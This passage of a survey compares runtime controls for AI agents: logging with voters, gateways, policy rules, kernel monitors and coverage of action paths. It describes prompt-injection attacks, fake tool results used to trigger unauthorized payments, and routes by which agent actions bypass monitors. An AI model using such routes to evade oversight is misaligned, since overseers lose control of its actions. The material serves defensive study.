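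Administrators set the voting rule through another type of entry, called a policy. The Decider can follow the first vote, accept an action if either of two voters approves it, or require both to approve. Under these rules, the agent fails closed if all its voters crash, since the Decider has no votes to act on. LogAct also has an `on_by_default` policy, which commits every action without a vote, though the log still records each action before it runs.

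The Executor is the most dangerous part because it may run code that the model has written. In the full design, it runs in a sandbox that cannot reach the machines that run the voters and the Decider, and it has no permission to write votes or commits. A voter can be a set of fixed rules or a language model. Voters that use a model normally have no access to the environment where the agent acts, because someone could have planted text there to manipulate them.

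Logging adds little overhead. In a 30-second programming task, the log grew to about 80 kilobytes, 70 of which were the harness's initial instructions to the model, and the agent spent most of its time waiting for the model.

### When a voter makes a mistake

Balakrishnan and colleagues define three properties to describe what can go wrong. Let $I_1, \ldots, I_n$ be the committed actions and $E_k$ the actual state of the environment after the Executor has supposedly carried out the first $k$ of them. Let $F_k$ be the state that would result from carrying them out faithfully. $S$ is the set of rules the administrators want, and $\tilde{S}$ is the approximation that the voters actually apply. For every $k$ up to $n$:

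$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Consistency:} &\quad E_k = F_k \\
\text{Safety:} &\quad F_k \text{ satisfies } S \\
\text{Enforced-Safety:} &\quad F_k \text{ satisfies } \tilde{S}
\end{aligned}
$$

The shop may want to refund only lamps that are broken ($S$), while its voter can only check whether the photograph shows a broken lamp ($\tilde{S}$). A customer with a working lamp can then get a refund by sending someone else's photograph of a broken one. Safety fails, but Enforced-Safety and Consistency hold, because the log is still accurate and the voter checks the next refund as usual. According to the paper, this should be the common case and the damage should be limited, though a voter with very poor rules could allow a disaster.

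Suppose instead that the voter approves code that alters the Executor, which then reports refunds as failed after making them. Consistency no longer holds, because the log and the customers' bank accounts disagree. The shop can't detect this from the log alone, but it can find the false reports by comparing the log with Stripe's records.

The worst mistake would be to approve code that replaces the voters or the Decider, since every later action would then pass. LogAct relies on isolation to keep even approved code from reaching them. The experiments used a weaker form of the design, in which the voters and the Decider ran as separate processes from the Executor, but the Driver ran together with it. Of the three versions the team built, only the one written from scratch can separate the Driver from the Executor. The version for Claude Code uses hooks that write each action to the log and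 wait for a response before the action runs.

These definitions initially assume that nobody else changes the environment. When others can change it, they may do so after a voter checks an action but before the action runs. The voter can still check whether the proposed action includes its own condition, as the shop's conditional database update did.

### Recovery after a crash

The Driver, the voters and the Decider can recover by loading a saved copy of their state and reading the log from that point. If a second Decider starts by accident, it writes the same decisions as the first, and the Executor ignores the duplicates. Two Drivers would each propose their own actions, so a new Driver first writes a log entry that names it as the only valid Driver. If that entry is number 9 and the old Driver's next proposal is number 10, every other part ignores that proposal.

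The Executor is harder to restart. If it crashed during the lamp refund, the log contains a commit but no result, and the money may or may not have gone out. LogAct aims to run each action at most once, so the new Executor doesn't retry the action. It writes a special result entry that reports the restart, and the Driver passes this to the model. The model can then propose ways to find out what happened, such as checking with Stripe whether the refund exists, and later propose to finish or undo the work. The voters review all these proposals. Balakrishnan and colleagues don't guarantee that the model will get this right. The shop must also cut off the old Executor, in case it is still running, or make sure that a repeated request does no harm.

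One recovery test used a task that computed a checksum, a short code for verifying files, for each of 2,000 folders. The task usually took a minute or two, but the eighth run passed three minutes, and the orchestrator stopped it after 1,184 folders. A recovery agent read the log, found the slow piece of code and rewrote it. After 31 seconds of preparation, it finished the remaining 816 folders in 0.36 seconds.

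This was a single run, and the task was easy to recover. The output file showed which folders were complete, and computing a checksum twice does no harm. If the task had been issuing refunds, a wrong guess about which ones had already been issued would cost money. The recovery agent also ran under `on_by_default`, so the run didn't test whether voters can supervise a recovery.

### The test on AgentDojo

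The team used AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark, to test whether the voters stop attacks. It gives an agent office-style tasks and sometimes hides hostile instructions in the data the agent reads, a technique called *prompt injection*. An attack succeeds if the agent follows the hidden instructions.

| Setup | Tasks completed without attacks | Successful attacks | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, no defence | 81.4% | 48.2% | 6.7 s |
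| Older model, rule-based voter | 49.5% | 1.4% | 10.6 s |
| Older model, rule-based and model voters | 78.4% | 1.4% | 12.2 s |
| Newer model, no defence | 91.8% | 0% | 13.3 s |

The rule-based voter stopped every harmful action. The remaining 1.4% of attacks only asked the agent to write something in its reply, so there was no intention for the voter to check. A shop using the same system could block a bad refund, but it could not stop the agent from telling one customer another's address in the chat.

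The rules also blocked many useful actions, so the team added a second voter that could override them. This voter used the same older model as the agent and ran only when the rules rejected an action. It read the user's request, earlier results and the first vote. Adding it brought the agent back to within three percentage points of its normal usefulness. Compared with no defence, the two voters increased average time by 82% and token use by 13%.

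The fall from 48.2% to 1.4% probably overstates how well the rules would work elsewhere. Balakrishnan and colleagues had a language model study the older model's runs and write the rules, then tested them on the same older model and benchmark. Rules made this way can fit the attacks they came from and miss new ones.

The second voter's good result also calls for caution, because the attacks in AgentDojo predate LogAct and weren't written to convince that voter. The test's policy let an action go ahead if either voter approved it, so an attacker who convinced the second voter could get past the rules. For a fixed limit such as the shop's 200 dollars, the policy should always require the rule-based voter's approval.

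The newer model was more useful and more resistant to attack than the defended older one, and took about the same time. It came out after AgentDojo, and the paper suggests its developers may have trained it on the benchmark or similar attacks. Its 0% attack success rate therefore doesn't show that it can resist new attacks. Because the rate is already 0%, this benchmark also can't show whether LogAct makes a current model safer.

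The test also measures the voters more than the log, since a harness hook that ran the same two checks would presumably have blocked the same actions. The log adds isolation, a history that voters can consult, and the ability to change the checks while the agent is working. In one run, the team added the rule-based voter after 312 seconds and the model voter after 655, without restarting the agent.

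### Logs that only keep records

Most logs only record what happened, and an investigator can't rely on them if someone has altered them. Ordinary programs can't edit a record in Kafka, but its design doesn't protect against malicious servers, so someone who controls the servers might change what readers receive.

A *hash chain* makes such changes detectable. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data, and changing the data almost certainly changes the hash. Each entry $e_i$ in the log gets a hash computed from its contents and the hash of the entry before it:

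$$h_i = H(h_{i-1},\, e_i)$$

If someone changes the chair refund in entry 5 from 420 dollars to 150, the hash of entry 5 no longer matches. Recomputing it makes the hash of entry 6 wrong, and so on to the end of the log. An intruder who can rewrite the entire log can recompute all these hashes quickly, so the shop has to send the latest hash regularly to someone the intruder can't reach, such as an outside auditor. The auditor can then detect any change to the entries before that hash. Changes to newer entries can still go unnoticed until the shop sends the next hash.

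The chain can't show that the log is complete. If the agent used a script to call Stripe directly and nobody logged the call, every hash is still correct. The chain also can't show that an entry was true when it was written. If a compromised harness falsely records that `supervisor_07` approved the refund, the chain preserves the false approval.

Other logs make it possible to reconstruct an agent's work. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, an open-source system that computes the agent's entire working state from an append-only log. The log includes model and tool responses, so ActiveGraph can replay a run without repeating the calls. In a demonstration of research on three companies for an investor, ActiveGraph logged 671 events, including 103 model calls and 48 tool calls. A reader can trace each claim in the final memos to the model call that produced it. In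 strict mode, ActiveGraph compares each event in a replay with the original run and stops at the first difference.

A replay of the lamp refund would use Stripe's recorded response instead of issuing another refund. But the agent did pay the first time, and Nakajima acknowledges that recording a tool's response makes only the replay safe. The recorded response also doesn't prove that the refund was paid. Nakajima notes in a follow-up, *Replay Is a Family of Assertions* (2026), that a stored hash "is not a provider receipt or proof of external commitment", so the shop needs Stripe's own records to prove payment.

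ActiveGraph can also *fork* a run by copying its log up to a chosen event and continuing from there. An investigator might fork the support agent's run just before the chair refund to see what the agent would have done with a lower limit. The fork's log doesn't include the original refund, and the agent makes live calls from that point on, so it could refund the customer a second time. To prevent this, the investigator should connect the fork to a test version of the payment service.

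Nakajima checked all 317,296 points where someone could fork 5,540 public logs. The software could rebuild the agent's recorded state at each one. But at 36,251 points, or 11%, the fork would separate a model request from its response, and under the check's rules the agent must not continue from there. At another 38%, the agent could continue only if it used the recorded response instead of repeating the call. Nakajima also examined 121 forks that users had actually made. None involved an effect outside the system, so they provide no evidence about forking a run that has paid a refund.

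## Experiments on automatic checks before tool calls

LogAct makes an agent wait for a vote, but the rules behind the vote determine which attacks get through. The same is true of a check in a harness or a gateway. A check's *false-negative rate* is the share of dangerous actions it lets through, and its *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless actions it blocks. A test has to report both, because a check that blocks everything has a false-negative rate of zero.

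### Scanning a call for suspicious text

Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, tested a firewall for tool calls. A small library in the agent's program catches each call, pauses the program and sends the call to a gateway, which works in three stages:

1. It extracts all the text from the arguments, down to 32 levels of nesting. If the arguments go deeper or contain more than 10,000 pieces of text, it flags the call as suspicious.
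2. It scans the text for 22 patterns in seven categories, such as `../` sequences that climb out of a folder. The text counts for more than the tool's name, so a harmless name does not hide a dangerous command.
3. It applies the company's policies, which are written as JSON schemas, and returns a decision. Aegis allows low-risk and medium-risk calls, blocks calls that break a policy, and holds high-risk calls for up to five minutes while a person decides.

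At the furniture shop, the refund for the broken chair would pass the scan at any amount, because `pi_5501` matches no pattern. Only a schema that sets a maximum amount would stop an oversized refund.

Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in the test and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). It added a delay of 8.3 milliseconds at the median and 23.1 milliseconds at the 99th percentile. The gateway ran locally, so a remote one would add network time, but the delay would still be small compared with a model's response time of a second or more.

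The perfect score is weak evidence of how the patterns would handle new attacks. Even if the 48 attacks were a random sample of what a company will face, the result would be compatible with missing about 6% of attacks. The sample wasn't random, because Yuan and colleagues took it from techniques that security guides and earlier benchmarks had documented, and those techniques fall into nearly the same categories as the 22 patterns. The test shows that the patterns catch the kinds of attack they were written for. It doesn't include an attacker who studies the patterns and rewords a command, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may miss unfamiliar variants.

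All six false alarms came from legitimate database queries like this one:

```sql
SELECT id FROM orders WHERE status = 'damaged' OR status = 'lost';
```

In *SQL injection*, a common attack, someone types `' OR 1=1` into a web form, which can turn a search for one customer into a search for all customers. An `OR` condition in a customer-number field strongly suggests an attack, but `OR` is ordinary in the full queries that an agent's database tool receives, and the pattern matches both. The shop could exempt its database tool from this pattern, as Yuan and colleagues suggest, but the tool would then lose that protection against real injections.

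The 1.2% false alarm rate also depends on how many of the 500 calls were such queries. At that rate, an agent making 10,000 harmless calls a day would trigger 120 false alarms. If the agent also met one real attack a day, reviewers would have to find it among those false alarms.

### A list of permitted recipients

Uchibeke (2026), in *APort Vault*, used attacks from a public contest with $6,500 in prizes. Participants made 4,371 attempts to persuade a simulated bank's agent to pay the wrong recipient. Uchibeke replayed these attempts against 14 models, with and without a fixed check that compares each transfer with a list of permitted recipients and limits.

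In 68,970 matched pairs of runs, the models made unpermitted transfers in 105 runs without the check and in none with it. Of all the runs with the check, 25,370 still included a successful payment, so it was not refusing everything.

The pairs differ only in the check, so the comparison isolates its effect well. The zero is less surprising than it looks, because the study counted a transfer as a failure if its recipient was off the list, and the check blocks exactly those transfers. The study did not count a failure if an attacker tricked the agent into paying a permitted recipient for no good reason.

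In 103 attempts, participants included a fake tool result in their messages saying that the recipient had already passed verification. This fooled seven of the 14 models and led to 111 unauthorized transfers when the agent received the whole conversation. The check never reads the conversation, so it stopped this attack.

The study included no ordinary customers, so it could not measure a false-positive rate. Uchibeke founded the company that develops the check, but released the data and scoring code.

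### How blocking calls can help an agent succeed

Checks usually reduce the amount of useful work an agent completes, but *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) reports a case where they increased it. The experiment used the airline part of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers under a written policy. The agent completes a task only if the database ends up in the correct state.

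The airline's tools accept any well-formed request. If a customer asks to cancel a ticket that the policy does not allow her to cancel, the tool cancels it anyway. The agent receives no error and may report success, but the database is now wrong and the task has failed. In 78% of the failures that Reddy and colleagues observed, the final state was wrong and no tool had returned an error.

The team added four short checks that read the proposed call and the current database. In simplified form, the most important one is:

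```
before cancel_reservation(id):
    read the booking from the database
    if the fare, timing, insurance and flight rules forbid cancellation:
        reject the call and return the reason
```

Blocking a call that would violate the policy leaves the database correct, so the agent can still complete the task by refusing the customer's request or offering something the policy allows.

| Agent | Completed without checks | Completed with checks |
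|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, 250 runs | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, 750 further runs | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| GPT-5.2, 250 runs | 61.2% | 71.6% |

GPT-4o mini is an old, cheap model, and nobody has repeated the GPT-5.2 result, which has a wide margin of error. Still, the gain for GPT-4o mini came mostly from the 26 tasks in which a check blocked something. Success on those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%, while the change on the other 24 could be due to chance.

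Checks that read the database help when customers lie. In one task, the customer gives false information to obtain a forbidden cancellation. The agents in the older and cheaper group handled this task correctly in all 16 runs with the checks and in at most one without them.

The checks fail in several ways:

- *A rule can be wrong.* The team compared blocked calls with the correct solution to each task. The cancellation check was right all 161 times, but the baggage check was wrong in 40 of 42 cases.
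- *The agent may not recover.* In one task it kept running into the same rejection and failed all five attempts.
- *The tool may already enforce the rule.* In τ²-bench's retail tasks, where the tools refuse many forbidden requests themselves, success went from 62.5% to 57.8%. That difference could be chance, but a bug in the added checks also blocked corrected requests that the tools would have accepted.
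- *The database may not contain the answer.* No lookup can settle a rule that depends on interpretation or human judgement.

The experiment does not show how much of the gain comes from blocking calls and how much from the explanation sent with each block. Reddy and colleagues also did not test whether stating the rules more forcefully in the prompt would work equally well. They repeated the experiment with new random seeds but the same 50 tasks, so the result may not hold for tasks that the people who wrote the checks had never seen.

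### Rules about where an argument came from

A check can look up in the database whether a booking is refundable, but it often can't look up whether an email address is safe to write to. That may depend on whether the user typed the address or the agent found it on a web page. In *ActGov*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) built a system whose rules use this kind of context.

For each proposed call, ActGov fills in a fixed set of fields. Ordinary code fills in some of them, such as whether the task permits the tool. A language model fills in others, but has to choose from a short list of values. For an argument's origin, these include `explicit_user_target` and `untrusted_injected_content`. Fixed rules then make the decision from the fields. Simplified, one of them reads:

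```
REFINE-UNTRUSTED-TARGET
    if the target's origin is untrusted_injected_content: deny
```

Suppose the shop's agent reads a product review with hidden text telling it to email the order list to an outside address. If the model labels the address as untrusted, the rule stops the email. If the model mislabels it as an address from the user, the rule lets the email through. Before deployment, the program Z3 searches every combination of field values for one that the rules permit but a stated safety requirement forbids. The search finds gaps in the rules but cannot correct a wrong label.

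Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov with four models on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark in which the agent often has to follow legitimate instructions from third parties. Two of the models gave these results:

| Model and benchmark | Successful attacks | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, AgentDojo | 6.1% → 0% | 87.8% → 75.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, AgentDyn | 8.6% → 0.7% | 76.7% → 60.0% |
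| Qwen3.6-flash, AgentDojo | 6.9% → 0% | 85.7% → 71.4% |
| Qwen3.6-flash, AgentDyn | 4.6% → 0.4% | 66.7% → 66.7% |

ActGov stopped nearly all the attacks, but in most cases the agent also completed fewer harmless tasks. This drawback matters more in ordinary use, where most tasks involve no attack. The trade-off might still be worthwhile for a shop if one successful attack could expose every customer's address.

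The rules transfer poorly between benchmarks. When Zhang and colleagues applied rules developed on AgentDojo to AgentDyn, DeepSeek V4 Pro completed 10.0% of harmless tasks. With rules developed on AgentDyn and applied to AgentDojo, it completed 22.4%. No attack succeeded in either test, but this is weak evidence of protection because the agent could do so little. The main results may also overstate ActGov's performance, because the team divided pairs of tasks and attacks into development and test halves, so the same task could appear in both.

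### Rules that follow data between files

A shell command such as `python report.py` does not show which files the program will read. *Tether*, whose rules come with machine-checked proofs, therefore runs the command on a disposable copy of the file system, holds any network requests and records what the program asks the operating system to do. It infers simple actions, such as "copy" and "upload", from this record. If the rules permit these actions, Tether makes the file changes permanent and releases the requests. Otherwise it discards both.

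Tether also gives every file a label, which passes to each copy. A simplified sample policy is:

```
on copy(source, target):
    label[target] = label[source]

on upload(file, website):
    if label[file] is Public: allow
    else: deny
```

The paper's example uses a sensitive list of servers and a harmless report:

| Step | Action | Label of the report afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
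| 1 | Upload `report.txt` | Public | Allow |
| 2 | Copy `servers.csv` over `report.txt` | Sensitive | Allow |
| 3 | Upload `report.txt` | Sensitive | Deny |

The commands in steps 1 and 3 are identical. Tether can still deny step 3 even if the agent first moves the list through five temporary files, because each copy carries the label.

The team replayed recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks. Tether blocked all 344 runs that contained an attack and wrongly blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless runs, or 4.7%. In 50 of the 74, the agent had edited a protected file without being asked to, so some companies would welcome those blocks. Another 17 blocks came after commands such as a search through every file on the machine, after which Tether treated the agent as having read the secrets.

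The score of 344 out of 344 covers only runs whose actions Tether can follow. It leaves out background processes and database queries, which Tether can block outright but cannot yet track in detail, and attacks whose harm lies in the meaning of the text, such as malicious code written into a file the agent may edit. The team revised its policy after trying it on benchmark runs, so new attacks and tasks would be a harder test. In a smaller experiment, an agent trying to get past Tether succeeded in 40% of attempts against an early version and in none after two rounds of repairs.

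### One call or the whole history

The shop's limit on a single refund is a *stateless* rule, which uses only the current request. Its limit on an order's total is *stateful*, because it also uses a record of earlier requests. Stateless rules cannot allow the first upload of the report and deny the second, because the two requests are identical.

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of using history in a check by applying two rules to the same recorded runs of GPT-4o on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The stateless rule flagged every transfer. The stateful rule flagged a transfer only if the payee had not appeared in earlier account data.

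| Rule | Successful attacks missed | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Flag every transfer | 20.8% | 44.0% |
| Flag transfers to unknown payees | 30.0% | 24.0% |

The stateful rule, which uses history, nearly halved the false alarms but missed more attacks. This test had only 25 harmless runs, but false alarms also fell in 700 harmless runs from many models, where the stateful rule removed 75. It could not add any, because it flags only some of the transfers that the stateless rule flags.

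Attackers can also target the record of earlier events that a stateful rule relies on. Kekatos and colleagues inserted one line into the text the agent had read, formatted to make the attacker's account look like a known payee. The stateful rule then missed 94% of the banking runs it had previously flagged. They repaired the rule so that it trusted a payee only if the name was returned by a lookup the agent had made, and the inserted line no longer worked. The weak and repaired rules gave the same results on the original runs, so only a test with an attacker could reveal the difference.

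AgentDojo cannot test the shop's rule that large refunds need approval, because its user speaks only once, at the start, and cannot approve anything later. None of the 6,899 GPT-4o runs contains an approval.

Some stateful rules are also much harder to write than others. Dogwood, the AWS language for rules about earlier requests, keeps a log of events but no labels on files. According to *Tether*, a precise Dogwood rule has to spell out each possible chain of copies. With $m$ ways to copy a file and chains of up to $k$ copies, the number of patterns is

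$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} m^j$$

With three ways to copy, chains of up to three copies give 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 patterns, and a chain of four copies gets past all of them. A broader rule could block every file written after the agent read the secret, but it would also stop harmless uploads. The team worked this out from the design of the languages and did not run Dogwood on the benchmarks.

A policy engine can get the history of earlier events from another program. Open Policy Agent, a common engine, judges each request separately unless it receives this history. *Agent Control Protocol* (2026) compares what Open Policy Agent and a stateful system can enforce, but not their speed. In one test, the stateless version of the protocol correctly refused all six requests but never started the cooling-off period that repeated refusals are meant to trigger.

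### Fixed rules against a model's judgement

*Tether* reports the most direct comparison. It tested an open-source version of Auto Mode, Claude Code's classifier for tool calls, on the same recorded runs, using Claude Sonnet 5. In one version of the test, the classifier also received Tether's policy as text.

| Check | Attacks missed | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 0 of 344 | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
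| Auto Mode, default rules | 29 of 344 (8.4%) | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
| Auto Mode with Tether's policy | 37 of 344 (10.8%) | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

Auto Mode missed attacks hidden inside scripts, whose effects the command line does not show, and sometimes gave different answers for the same run. But the test favoured Tether because it used only runs that Tether could follow. The model still came close to Tether on LinuxArena, one of the two benchmarks. With Tether's policy, it missed 2 of 145 attacks there and blocked 1.7% of harmless runs, while Tether blocked 5.0%. The team counted 28.2% of runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other as requiring an understanding of the content, which fixed rules cannot provide.

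Fixed rules are probably much faster than model judges, though no study here timed both kinds of check on the same calls. Aegis added 8.3 milliseconds, and the payment check in Uchibeke's earlier work took a median of 53 milliseconds. A model judge needs at least one more model call, which can take a second or more. Zhang and colleagues describe ActGov as fast but give no times, and its rules have to wait for a model to fill in some of the fields. Tether's recording method slowed its experiments noticeably, but the paper does not report by how much.

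Writing fixed rules takes more work. Tether needed 24 rules, plus labels and permitted websites for each task, and a language model helped draft and revise them. For ActGov, GPT-5.5 proposed rules over ten rounds and people reviewed them. Zhang and colleagues also tried five rounds without human review and with half the development data. Attacks still succeeded at most 0.7% of the time, but DeepSeek V4 Pro completed fewer harmless tasks. It completed 60.0% with the reviewed rules, 53.3% with rules it had written itself, and about 30% with rules from two other models. People may therefore be most useful for finding rules that block too much.

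Small mistakes in fixed rules can cause automatic checks to miss attacks. Kekatos and colleagues searched tool names for "ack", short for "acknowledge", to find approvals. The letters also appear in "Slack", so their program mistook some messaging tools for approvals. Fixing this and a second naming error raised the share of successful attacks they detected from 61.6% to 70.1%.

### Which numbers belong together

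Tether and Auto Mode can be compared because they judged the same runs. The same goes for the two rules about bank transfers, and for agents with and without the airline checks. Ranking Aegis, the airline checks, ActGov and Tether against each other would be a mistake, since their false alarms measure different things:

| Check | Reported cost to harmless work |
|---|---|
| Aegis | 6 of 500 calls flagged |
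| Airline checks | 63 of 320 blocks were wrong, across five candidate checks |
| ActGov | Up to 16.7 percentage points fewer tasks completed |
| Tether | 74 of 1,590 runs blocked |

Aegis's 1.2% looks better than Tether's 4.7%, but a run contains many calls. If each call has a 1.2% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, the chance of at least one in a run of 50 calls is

$$1 - 0.988^{50} \approx 45\%$$

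The airline figure is the share of blocks that were wrong, so it has yet another denominator. It doesn't measure how many harmless calls went through.

Attack results are similarly hard to compare, even on the same benchmark. LogAct's voters and ActGov were both tested on AgentDojo, but without defenses, the attacks succeeded nearly half the time against the older model in LogAct's test and at most 6.9% of the time against the models in ActGov's. LogAct therefore had far more successful attacks to prevent, so the size of its improvement doesn't show that its rules are better.

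## Measurements of which actions each control point sees

The error rates in those experiments describe only the actions that reached a check. The furniture shop's gateway could judge every refund correctly and still do nothing about a file the agent deletes on its own machine. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, studied coverage by itself, meaning which of an agent's actions a control examines, whether or not it then makes the right decision.

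### Fifteen paths from decision to effect

An *action path* is a route by which a model's decision can take effect. Toyoda and colleagues collected the paths from real harnesses and found 15, in nine families:

| Family | Paths |
|---|---|
| Inside the harness process | A tool whose effect stays in memory; a tool that writes files or opens connections itself (a "direct operation") |
| Programs the harness starts | A command that ends during the tool call; a background process that outlives it |
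| Network connections | A direct connection to a remote service; a request to a local helper program |
| Remote tool servers | A tool call over HTTP |
| Local tool servers | A tool call over stdio; a tool call over another local channel |
| Tools inside tools | A harness tool that itself calls a tool server |
| Delegation | A task given to a sub-agent |
| Deferred work | A task given to a scheduler or similar service |
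| Outside the tool-call mechanism | An effect the harness produces from the model's text without a tool call; a protocol request other than a tool call; a request from a tool server back to the harness |

Some of these paths differ only in what a check could cover. The check on a tool call covers a command that ends during the call, but a background process keeps working after the call ends, and the harness makes no new check on what it does then.

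The team settled on the list in discussion with two AI models, and nothing proves that it is complete.

### Eight placements for a control

The study compares eight arrangements:

- *No control.*
- *A plain gateway*, which receives the tool calls sent over HTTP.
- *A gateway with an egress block.* Egress is outgoing network traffic, and the network refuses it by default.
- *A gateway for all tools*, which has the same block and also receives calls to local tool servers.
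- *Harness permissions*, the harness's own rules about which calls may run.
- *Harness permissions plus a plain gateway.*
- *A policy engine inside the agent's process*, which checks arguments as the harness sends out a call.
- *The kernel*, the core of the operating system, which programs have to ask when they open a file, start another program or make a connection.

An action is *checked* if its route crosses the control. A refund that the gateway wrongly allows still counts as checked. An action is *prevented* if something outside the policy, such as a network filter, blocks it, and *bypassed* if it neither crosses the control nor is blocked.

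From the routes, Toyoda and colleagues derived what each placement should cover. In this condensed version, a dash means bypassed, and the three placements that involve the harness share a column because their results are the same:

| Path | Plain gateway | Gateway with egress block | Gateway for all tools | Harness placements | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call over HTTP | Checked | Checked | Checked | Checked | Checked |
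| Tool call over stdio or another local channel (2 paths) | – | – | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| Tool with effects only in memory | – | – | – | Checked | – |
| Command that ends during the call | – | – | – | Checked | Checked |
| Direct connection | – | Prevented | Prevented | – | Checked |
| Direct operation, local helper, background process, request from a tool server (4 paths) | – | – | – | – | Checked |
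| Scheduled task | – | – | – | – | Depends |
| Tool inside a tool, protocol request other than a tool call (2 paths) | Depends | Depends | Depends | – | Checked |
| Sub-agent | Depends | Depends | Depends | Depends | Checked |
| Effect produced from the model's text | – | Depends | Depends | – | Checked |
| **Checked in every setup** | **1** | **1** | **3** | **5** | **13** |

"Depends" means the outcome varies with how the developer connects the parts. For example, the harness covers a sub-agent's actions if the sub-agent sends its calls through the same harness code or inherits the same rules.

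No placement achieves complete mediation, which means checking every request. A plain gateway checks one path out of 15, but the share of actions it checks depends on how many take that path. When the gateway holds the Stripe key, every refund takes the path it checks.

Toyoda and colleagues also sorted existing products by placement, relying mostly on documentation. Gateways were the largest group, and most products had one of the narrower kinds of coverage.

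### What a control can read

The kernel's wide coverage comes with little detail. The 150-dollar lamp refund would look quite different at each point:

| Placement | What it can read | The lamp refund there |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | The request's body and headers | `issue_refund`, `pi_5620`, 15000 |
| Harness permissions | The tool, its arguments and the session | The same, plus the turn of the conversation it came from |
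| Policy engine in the process | Argument values | `pi_5620` and 15000, without the tool's name |
| Kernel | File names, network endpoints and the history of processes | A connection from the harness to the gateway |

An order lookup would produce the same kind of connection, so a kernel rule about that connection would block both actions or neither. The kernel also handles events from programs unrelated to the agent, and the control has to separate these from the agent's events.

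How much this matters depends on the rules a company wants to apply. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) sorted 1,361 rules from the instruction files of 64 software projects in their paper on *ActPlane*, a control that works in the kernel. Of these rules, 45% could be matched to events such as starting a program or opening a file, 38% concerned the contents of files, and 17% concerned only the agent's reasoning or style. A kernel control like this would cover most paths but could therefore apply fewer than half of the rules.

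Control points nearer the model also lack some information. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) applied one policy through a wrapper in the agent's code, a gateway, a network proxy and a harness hook. The wrapper could read every argument but no network destination. The proxy could read the destination, but it could not apply a rule about delegation because a web request has no field for the chain of people and agents who delegated a task.

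Shaw used the wrapper as the baseline and tried 1,540 test cases at each of the other three points. Many cases could not be carried because of how the test software was set up. Excluding those, the gateway could not carry 317 cases, the hook 331 and the proxy 367, each between a fifth and a quarter of the 1,540. When a point could carry a case, its decision matched the wrapper's, except in five cases where a defect kept the hook from consulting the policy. The cases were synthetic and ran on a system that Shaw built, so the proportions would differ elsewhere.

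### Replaying 15 actions

A control's log cannot list an action that never reached the control. The guardscope test therefore compares the log with the output of a separate sensor, Tracee. Tracee runs in the kernel using eBPF, a Linux feature that lets small programs run there.

Each run goes through the same steps:

1. The test program sets up one placement and loads a policy.
2. It sends an action that the policy must deny. It continues only if the control refuses the action and records the refusal.
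3. It replays 15 fixed actions through an agent harness. No live model takes part, so every run contains the same actions.
4. It compares the control's records with the sensor's.

Without the second step, a control that had started but not yet loaded its rules would produce false bypasses. The comparison also tests refusals. If a control reports that it denied an action, the sensor must record no effect from that action.

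The 15 actions use only four of the 15 paths: tool calls over HTTP, tool calls over stdio, direct connections and direct operations. Seven are tool calls and two are direct connections. The other six are direct operations, which write files, start programs or read credentials without a tool call that the harness could check.

Toyoda and colleagues used Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit as the main gateway and ActPlane in the kernel. The harness, Pi, supplied its own permissions and policy engine. The results were:

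| Placement | HTTP tool calls | stdio tool calls | 2 direct connections | 6 direct operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gateway | Checked | – | – | – |
| Gateway with egress block | Checked | – | Prevented | – |
| Gateway for all tools | Checked | Checked | Prevented | – |
| Harness placements | Checked | Checked | – | – |
| Kernel (ActPlane) | – | – | 1 checked | Checked |

The measurements above the kernel matched the derivation. A second harness, OpenClaw, gave the same counts with the plain gateway, which suggests that the result comes from the placement rather than one harness's code.

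A control in the kernel could in principle have checked all 15 actions, because all four exercised paths are within its reach. ActPlane checked only seven, allowing six and killing one program as it started. It missed all seven tool calls and one of the two direct connections.

A kernel control examines only the events its developers attach it to. Zheng and colleagues attached ActPlane to events such as starting programs, opening and writing files, and making connections. Those events don't include the tool-call traffic in this test, and the documentation describes the gap that let the connection through. A buyer should therefore ask which kernel events a product covers, since running in the kernel only makes coverage possible.

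Placement also affects when a control can act. ActPlane can block some operations before they happen, but in the mode that the guardscope test used, it monitors events and can kill the responsible program only after the operation. ActPlane also failed to load on two other Linux kernel versions that the team tried.

Still, ActPlane covered what the harness placements missed. In its developers' own tests, it also detected more violations than checks on tool calls did. Across 114 recorded runs that broke a rule, some through a program started by a harmless-looking command, ActPlane detected 77% of the violations, while three checks on tool calls detected between 34% and 40%. ActPlane slowed replayed agent work by 1.9% and a heavy software build by up to 8.4%.

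The guardscope runs did not test 11 of the 15 paths, including every cell marked "depends". Those entries are inferred from the routes, which is fairly safe for a gateway that plainly never receives a file write, but less safe for the kernel, where the one product tested saw far fewer actions than its position would allow.

### Combining controls

A shop that uses both harness permissions and a gateway checks each refund twice. In the guardscope test, this combination checked all seven tool calls and missed the other eight actions, the same result as harness permissions alone.

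Gateways and harness rules both sit on the route of a tool call, so adding a second one gives more detail about the same actions. Direct operations, requests to local helpers, background processes, scheduled tasks, and requests from a tool server back to the harness pass through no control above the kernel, and adding more gateways or harness rules does not change this.

Combining such controls can add some coverage, so Toyoda and colleagues' conclusion that it adds only detail is slightly too strong as a general claim. If the shop used an egress block alongside harness permissions, the block would prevent the direct connections that the harness misses. A gateway might also check some of the paths marked "depends". Even so, controls above the kernel would cover at most ten of the 15 paths.

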